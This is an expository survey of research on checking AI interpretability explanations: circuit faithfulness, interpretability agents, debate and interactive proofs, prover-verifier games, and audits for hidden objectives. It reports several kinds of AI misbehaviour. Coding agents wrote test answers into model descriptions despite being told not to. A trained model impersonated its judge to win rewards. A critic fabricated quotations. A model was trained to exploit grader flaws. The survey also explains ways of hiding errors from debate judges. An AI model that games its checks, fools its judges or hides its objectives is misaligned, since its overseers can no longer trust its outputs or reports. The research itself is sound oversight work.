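Different methods find different circuits for the same behaviour, and researchers usually prefer the one with the higher faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether that is a good way to choose in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage. Four of their tasks used ordinary language models, and ten used small models built around a known mechanism.

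For each circuit, they patched everything outside it and took two measurements on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness score measured how close the circuit's probabilities were to the full model's, using KL divergence. The behavioural test measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the year-completion task, a correct one. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the behavioural test.

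They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. The fourth, Edge-SP, learns through training which connections to keep. The table covers the four language-model tasks. A loss is how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit did on the behavioural test, averaged over the misranked pairs.

| Method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
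|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

With values from other prompts, the more common choice, the mistakes are frequent but mostly small. The losses were larger when Geng and colleagues made the circuits themselves by swapping components in and out of published ones. On the year-completion task with zeros, the score misranked 53.4% of these pairs, more than random choice would, and the circuit it ranked higher was 25.5 points worse on average. Two other common faithfulness scores misranked about as many of the discovered circuits as KL divergence did.

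Some of these reversals occur because the two measurements differ. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has almost the same probabilities but a different answer, while one that gives 90% and 10% has the same answer but very different probabilities. The first circuit scores better on KL divergence and the second on the behavioural test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements can disagree in this way, and it isn't obvious that the first circuit is the worse explanation.

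They attribute much of the misranking to *context distortion*. Patching everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they may behave differently than in the full model. A circuit can then score well because it handles these artificial inputs well. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the full model's values at some of the patched connections, leaving both circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

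The search could try up to 50 random sets for each pair, so a few of the 96 may be due to luck, but probably not most. The behavioural test also used patching, so it too measures circuits in somewhat artificial conditions, and nobody has a test of a circuit in isolation that avoids this. For small networks, a certified circuit at least has a guaranteed limit on its error over a whole region. For a large language model, a regulator who sees only that a company's circuit beat its rivals on faithfulness has little reason to believe that it is the best account of the model.

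### Six published circuits and an AI researcher

Once people have a circuit, they still have to work out what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Claude Opus 4.1. They chose six circuits that researchers had already explained in published work, and gave the agent a list of each circuit's components and 20 example prompts.

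The best-known of the six concerns prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small completes this with "Mary". In the published explanation, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

The agent studied one component at a time. It could look at where a head attends, see which words the head's output favours, and replace the head's activation with its activation from another prompt. In each round, it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to tell them apart. It noticed that one name mover head attended to the person who was not giving anything. It then tried prompts in which people talk instead of give, prompts with three people, and prompts about companies. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient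 of an action, which is close to the published description but narrower.

Over three runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged which of the experts' descriptions each explanation matched. Haklay and colleagues call the results competitive with the experts', though not consistently a match. They spend most of the paper explaining why readers should not give this result too much weight.

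One reason is that Claude remembered much of the circuit for Mary and John from published work. When asked about it without running any experiments, Claude named all three name movers and all four heads that suppress the repeated name, though it made some mistakes, such as adding two wrong heads to another group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiment, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the original paper, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed the role of memory. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude did not recall the published findings but guessed a broadly similar algorithm from a single example prompt.

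The expert answers were not always reliable either. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. If the agent gave a more accurate explanation than the experts, it would count as an error.

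The experiments that the agent designed also made little difference to its score. When Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed set of results for each component and asked for an explanation in one go, it did about as well as the agent. The agent's extra experiments may have produced better-tested explanations, but a comparison of final answers can't show that.

### Was Claude using the evidence?

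To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the Mary and John circuit. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown to Claude = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed at lower levels of noise but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Noise should have made little difference if Claude had only been reciting the published answer, so Claude was using the evidence at least in part. Memory may still have helped, since a model might drop a remembered answer when the results seem to contradict it. The steady accuracy at lower noise levels could mean that Claude relied on memory or that it recognised the pattern through the noise.

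They also devised a measure that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends, then separately those that determine what it writes, and averaged the resulting changes in output. They used this average as the distance between the two heads. A head's score under a particular grouping is then

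(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high score means that heads in the same group really are interchangeable.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
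| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems did better than chance, but the experts clearly outperformed them on three of the five tasks. The AI systems' results also varied widely between runs. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' score, although its average was slightly below zero. Running the agent many times and keeping the highest-scoring grouping would improve the groups but not necessarily the explanations, because the score measures only which heads belong together, not whether each group is described correctly.

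### A benchmark with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) uses networks whose mechanisms are known in advance, which avoids both doubtful labels and famous circuits. Each of its 84 small transformers was compiled from a short program. Further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each part of the program in a known component. One network computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, so c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One of its components detects each x and another computes the average. The benchmark has 163 components in total.

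Khan and colleagues' agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent can propose another, up to three in all. It then assigns each component to one of five categories, describes what the component does, and infers the task of the whole network. Two AI models graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower grade. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

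| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks correctly identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that always chose the most common category would score 44%. The descriptions matter more for an explanation, and they were often wrong or only partly right. Stronger models are now available, so current agents would probably do better.

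The three stronger models rarely had trouble forming a hypothesis that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing it. Although GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, nearly half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet's code nearly always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network to test its explanation in only 15 cases. It only observed the network in 12, and in the other four it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. An explanation inferred from the examples alone may be correct, but it gives no more assurance than the examples did, because it would be the same for any network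 that handled them correctly.

The benchmark was also a poor guide to performance on a real language model. Khan and colleagues had three of the models explain the ten components of a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, and had people judge the explanations. Claude Sonnet got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven wrong. It often labelled a component important because the component's output pointed towards the right answer, even when removing it made little difference.

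*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives a more favourable account of repeated experiments. To explain a single feature, its agent predicts which prompts will activate the feature and which similar ones will not, runs them, and revises its explanation up to four times. In one case, the agent first described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. In its revised explanations, it added that the text also had to be in informal French.

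Depending on the model, one of the revised explanations scored higher than the original for 64% to 83% of features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original was compared with up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revised one would score highest about 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that experiments can help, but it does not show how often they do.

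### Models designed for machine readers

Developers can make a model easier to read instead of improving the AI that reads it. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with statistical models that predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and location. They had coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent new kinds of model that would predict accurately and print a description of themselves that a language model could use.

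To measure how readable a model is, Singh and colleagues fit it to artificial data and show only its printed description to GPT-4o, which then has to answer questions about the model's behaviour. For example, the description might be

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and the question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, or which input value would produce a given output. The coding agents could see their results on 43 such tests and on 65 real datasets. After each attempt, they revised the model and tried again. Singh and colleagues kept another 157 tests for the final evaluation.

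The most accurate existing model, TabPFN, passed only 17% of the final tests. One of the new models, HingeEBM, passed 71% and was almost as accurate, with an average accuracy rank of 0.19 compared with TabPFN's 0.16 (0 is best, 1 is worst). Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but was far less accurate.

The new models also helped AI agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave four agents research questions about 13 datasets, and GPT-4o scored their analyses against those of human experts. Access to the models raised the agents' scores by 8% to 73%. The weakest agent went from 4.4 to 7.5 out of 10, while the strongest, which had less room to improve, went from 8.1 to 8.7. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models had little effect, so the gain didn't come just from mentioning such tools in the prompt.

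HingeEBM's combination of accuracy and readability has a catch, however, because its printed equation is not the whole model. It fits a set of bent lines to the data and prints a simplified version with a single slope for each input. If enough of the error remains, it adds a second, more complicated model to correct its predictions, and the description doesn't mention this. Singh and colleagues show what it printed for data in which the effect of x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above:

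y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

If x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the equation gives about −3.2, but the true value is −0.6. The model itself would presumably be much closer to the truth than its description, because the hidden part captures the change in slope. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different kind of model. Such a description may be acceptable as a quick summary of a dataset, but it would be unacceptable as an explanation for assurance, because someone could understand every word of it and still be wrong about what the system does.

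Some of the coding agents cheated more directly by writing the answers to the tests into the descriptions, which Singh and colleagues had told them not to do. The cheating came to light because those models did well on the 43 tests that the agents could see and much worse on the others. The scores also depend on which language model reads the descriptions. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o on the original 43 tests, HingeEBM scored 50% and TabPFN close to zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

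The experiment used tables with at most 50 columns and did not test explanations of language models. The descriptions were short enough for people to read. The coding agents often set strict limits on length, which made the descriptions easier for the language model to use. The experiment therefore shows that developers can adapt a model to a machine reader, but it does not show that the machine can use an explanation too long for a person to read.

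### What an agent's verdict is worth

Unlike a proof checker, an AI agent can start with only a list of attention heads, form a hypothesis in English, write an experiment to test it, and revise the hypothesis if the results contradict it.

But no theorem limits how often an agent accepts a false explanation. Its error rate has to be estimated from tests, which can be misleading if the agent has seen the answers or the experts were wrong. Gemini's results on Llama also show that a good score on small artificial networks may not carry over to a larger, naturally trained network.

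Longer explanations are more likely to contain errors. If an agent describes each component correctly 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it will describe a ten-component circuit without error only about 9% of the time. An agent that is 99.9% accurate would still get about 1,000 of a million features wrong, and a dangerous mechanism might be among them.

Running the agent several times helps only with errors that vary from run to run. A second model may share the errors that every run makes, just as Claude and GPT-5 had both learned about the same circuit. The coding agents that wrote test answers into their models' descriptions also show that an AI producer can exploit an AI reader's weaknesses without being asked. Protocols in which AI systems question or challenge one another may make such a reader more reliable. Without such a protocol, anyone who relies on an agent's verdict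 has to include the agent, its tools and whatever it remembers from training in the trusted base.

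## Checking a long explanation by questioning its author

Complexity theorists have found methods for questioning an untrusted author. Unlike an AI agent's verdict, these methods have a proven limit on errors, and they can take far less work than reading everything the author wrote.

The basic form is the *interactive proof*, which *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes as a dialogue of challenges and responses. A weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The verifier chooses questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. Soundness is therefore probabilistic, meaning that the verifier may accept a false claim, but only with a small probability, however clever the prover's answers are.

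### A random test of a matrix product

Suppose a prover has multiplied two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that the product is C. Redoing the work by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the verifier instead picks a vector r of n random 0s and 1s and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, and the test needs three such products.

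For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The true product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the prover claims that the last entry is 5. With r = (0, 1), the left side is (1, 3) and the right side is (1, 5), so the verifier catches the error. The verifier also catches it with r = (1, 1), but misses it with (1, 0) or (0, 0) because the two sides agree.

Each round misses an error at most half the time. If column j of C contains a wrong entry, changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of that error, so the two sides can't agree for both values. The chance that twenty rounds all miss an error is therefore less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, the twenty rounds take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, compared with 10¹² for computing the product by the schoolbook method.

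The verifier must choose r after the prover has committed to C, because a prover who knew r in advance could make up a wrong matrix that passes the check.

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in a transformer, so someone who pays a company to run a large network could use this check to confirm the results without repeating the work. (If the company wants to keep its weights secret, it needs a zero-knowledge proof.) Because of rounding, the two sides of the check may differ slightly even when the prover is honest, so the verifier has to allow a small difference, and a small enough error can pass.

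Adding more rounds extends interactive proofs to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. Adi Shamir proved this in 1992, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. But these proofs need not explain anything. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), someone who has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could make experts statistically certain of that without revealing anything about the proof except a limit on its length.

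### Two AI systems and a judge

These methods need a task with an exact mathematical definition. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the main theorems fail when the task depends on a black box such as human judgement. Efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 and called it *debate*. Two AI systems take opposite sides and narrow their dispute until a judge can settle it. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. It states the halfway result, its opponent says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step.

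The disputed step can also be a matter of fact or judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a debate about a large change to a program. The critic objects to one function, then to one call the function makes to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

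The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 protocol, an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a person would read the same small number of sentences from a contract whether it had ten pages or a thousand. However, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean to prove their main theorem for inconsistent human judges.

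### An error that neither side can find

If an argument isn't fully written out, a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose a debater claims that 2^67 − 1 is prime, divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten statements must be false, but the opponent can't tell which. Lucas showed in 1876 that this number isn't prime without finding a factor, and computers now do the same for much larger numbers. If the opponent picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

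In *Prover-estimator debate*, the prover still divides the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward that depends on how wrong the estimate was. In the example, the estimator gives each statement a 10% chance of being false. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is will probably choose a true statement, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about one point.

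Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort, even if neither can find the flaw. The guarantee of comparable effort depends on having few subclaims at each step, because the bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

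An honest prover can win too, but only with a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three coauthors later found and corrected the error.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the probabilities with a spot check. Suppose the prover claims that most papers in a field support some assumption, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers are on the list wrongly. A paper picked at random from the list is then a false entry with probability

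(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

The opponent doesn't need to know where the errors are. But if the prover lists only 50 of 99 papers, a single false entry could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let the opponent win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors.

Each chosen subclaim can be divided again in the same way. With three levels, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim, so 300 debates would all miss it less than 1% of the time. If there are 99 subclaims at each step, a full search would cover 970,299 subclaims. The 1/64 minimum holds for each individual false claim, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

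Some correct arguments, such as mathematical proofs, are unavoidably sensitive because one wrong step makes them fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for the rest.

Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and show that a single prover is sometimes enough. If a conclusion would still hold with a fraction ε of the human judgements behind it wrong, the verifier needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to 1/ε. This method is also a kind of spot check, and it also excludes arguments that are sensitive to a few wrong judgements.

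### Debate in practice

The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, but a human verifier can make mistakes, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve. The debates helped, but guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is much too low for assurance. Weighted voting by groups of judges reached 65.3%.

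The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a regulator could test whether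 both conditions hold before relying on a debate.

Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy was falling. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%.

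The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it learned to win almost every debate with long criticisms. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Accuracy still held up better than without a critic, so a debate can improve a model's answers even when much of what the debaters say is false. The debate's transcript is therefore not necessarily a reliable explanation.

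### Training models to give checkable answers

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They alternated between training a small verifier to recognise correct solutions and training a larger prover to convince it. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when playing a "helpful" role, and for incorrect ones that did so when playing a "sneaky" role.

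People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They struggled with those from a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions became largely unintelligible late in training. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

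Kim and Lee avoided the tax by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A model trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Kirchner and colleagues call the rewriting model faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, so the rewrite may reach that answer by a different route. They say explicitly that a legible solution lets people check the answer, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Such a solution can justify an output, but it doesn't explain the network that produced it.

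A trained verifier is also not guaranteed to reject every false solution. The *self-proving models* that Noga Amit and colleagues proposed in 2024 must instead convince a fixed verifier that people specify by hand. For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6 and add that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

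According to Chen and colleagues, soundness in this approach has its usual meaning, while completeness holds only on average over the inputs. A poorly trained model might therefore fail to prove its correct answers, but it couldn't make the verifier accept wrong ones more often than the protocol allows. The method works only for questions that already have an interactive proof.

### Questions about a whole network

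Some claims about a network do reduce to checkable steps. If an explanation predicts where an attention head will attend on a given prompt, a judge can run the network to check. A critic could refute a claim about all prompts by naming one on which it fails. But someone has to find that prompt, which could be as hard as finding a factor of a large number if the failure depends on a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the model that Hubinger and colleagues trained.

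Suppose a company claims that at least 99% of its million feature descriptions are accurate. If that is false, 300 random checks would find at least one error more than 95% of the time. If the company instead claims that every description is accurate, a single error would make the claim false, and 300 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, a company that argued for this second claim by listing the million descriptions would lose the debate even if all of them were accurate.

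Checking that an explanation is complete is harder still, because the claim concerns mechanisms that aren't on the list. A judge can't pick a missing mechanism at random, and nobody has yet broken "nothing important is missing" into steps a person or program could check. Compact proofs avoid the problem by assuming the worst about whatever is missing, but they don't yet work for large networks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which trains verifiers that can question a model but can't see its weights, proposes combining the two approaches in future work.

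## What is lost when no person reads the explanation

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand small arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. Nobody could repeat that work by hand, and the proof started a debate about what people lose when a machine checks a proof instead of a person. Though the debate was about mathematics and software, its main arguments also apply to AI assurance.

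### Proofs that nobody can survey

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can check every step from beginning to end. Nobody had done this for the proof of the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment, because their belief depends on evidence that a machine worked properly.

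Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, then starts leaving out the longer parts and assuring readers that they are correct. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof. "The computer says" has the same form. If it deserves more trust, that is because engineering and physics, not the proof, give people good evidence that computers are reliable.

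The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that even a careful reading does not settle whether a proof is right. Mathematicians become confident in a theorem gradually, as they discuss it, teach it, simplify its proof and use it in other work. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would do this for them. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who leaves a 300-line program with a verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They also warned that people who think a system has been proved correct tend to remove its safety margins, which makes any failure more severe.

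The record since 1979 favours machine checking. Human readers had accepted Alfred Kempe's false 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood refuted it. Referees worked for years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and reported that they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales now lists both theorems among those that proof assistants have checked down to the basic rules of logic. De Millo and colleagues were right that few people would read such proofs, but a different social process has developed, in which mathematicians debate and reuse definitions in Mathlib and volunteers recompile important proofs.

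In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek offer a general defence of this kind of trust. They write about computer simulations, which often have too many steps for anyone to follow. According to their *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: methods for verifying and validating the program, tests of whether its results are robust, its record of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts.

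Proof checkers do well by these standards, since people can inspect a small kernel and check its results against other kernels. AI judges do much worse, because their error rates vary between tasks and nobody can inspect their reasoning in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken believing a model because of its track record to believing an oracle, and want people to believe it because of the content of an explanation instead.

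In assurance, a track record also provides little evidence about a hostile producer, because it comes mostly from people who wanted correct answers. Being right most of the time is also a low standard for a claim that a system will not cause a catastrophe. Verified kernels offer stronger assurance than a track record, but only for claims that someone can state formally.

### Understanding as a goal

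Even a perfect checker would not make anyone understand a result. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can now produce solutions much faster than people can discuss and simplify them.

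Other mathematicians see less of a break with the past. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas about what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that interpreting the work of AI systems may likewise take "a village of mathematicians". Hales cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliably supports science, and proof checkers contribute directly to both.

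Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a position between these in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The essay uses the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Lean can play the sceptic, but a human sceptic also learns from the exercise. Friedman's example, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line crosses a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, and trying is what convinces them. A Lean certificate gives its recipient the conclusion without that experience.

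In assurance, understanding is mainly a means to an end. A patient with an insulin pump wants it to be safe, and loses nothing if nobody finds its proof illuminating. Medicine has long worked this way. Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it worked. The appeal to authority is also less troubling here, because most people would rely on authority even if the explanation were human-readable. They would take the word of an auditor who had read and understood it.

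Understanding a model has practical uses that a certificate can't fully replace. If a company retrains its model, a certificate for the old weights no longer applies, but someone who understands the model is better placed to judge what the change may have affected. Understanding also helps people decide which properties to check.

### Dangers that nobody specified

A reader may notice a problem that a checker would miss because nobody thought to test for it. The best-documented example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). A neural network made the most accurate predictions. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

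The rule was true of the data, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment had worked. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent those patients home. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see, so they decided not to use it on patients. A correct proof that the network met an accuracy target would not have revealed the danger.

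Once people had noticed the problem, however, they could have turned it into a specification:

predicted risk with asthma ≥ predicted risk for the same patient without asthma

A neural-network verifier could in principle check this for every patient in a given range, which no reader could do. The example supports having people read something, but they read a short rule from a different model, not a full explanation of the network.

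There is similar evidence for language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something about it was worrying. No specification could have named the problem in advance. Three teams, which had access to the weights and the training data, found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

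The successful teams used tests, searches of the training data and labels for the model's features, and none of them read a complete account of how the model worked. No such account exists for any large language model, so nobody knows how many more dangers people would notice by reading one. AI agents can also do open-ended searches. Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many runs. Current agents are far more capable than those of 2025. But an AI auditor might share a blind spot with the model it audits, so human readers would remain useful even if they were no better than the agents on average.

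### Repair and legal duties

After a system fails, people want to know why so that they can repair it and decide who is responsible. A certificate of good behaviour helps them little, though a verifier's counterexample at least shows them an input that causes a failure. An explanation ought to help more, but it doesn't always. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used patching to find the layers in which a language model seemed to store particular facts, but the results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change a fact.

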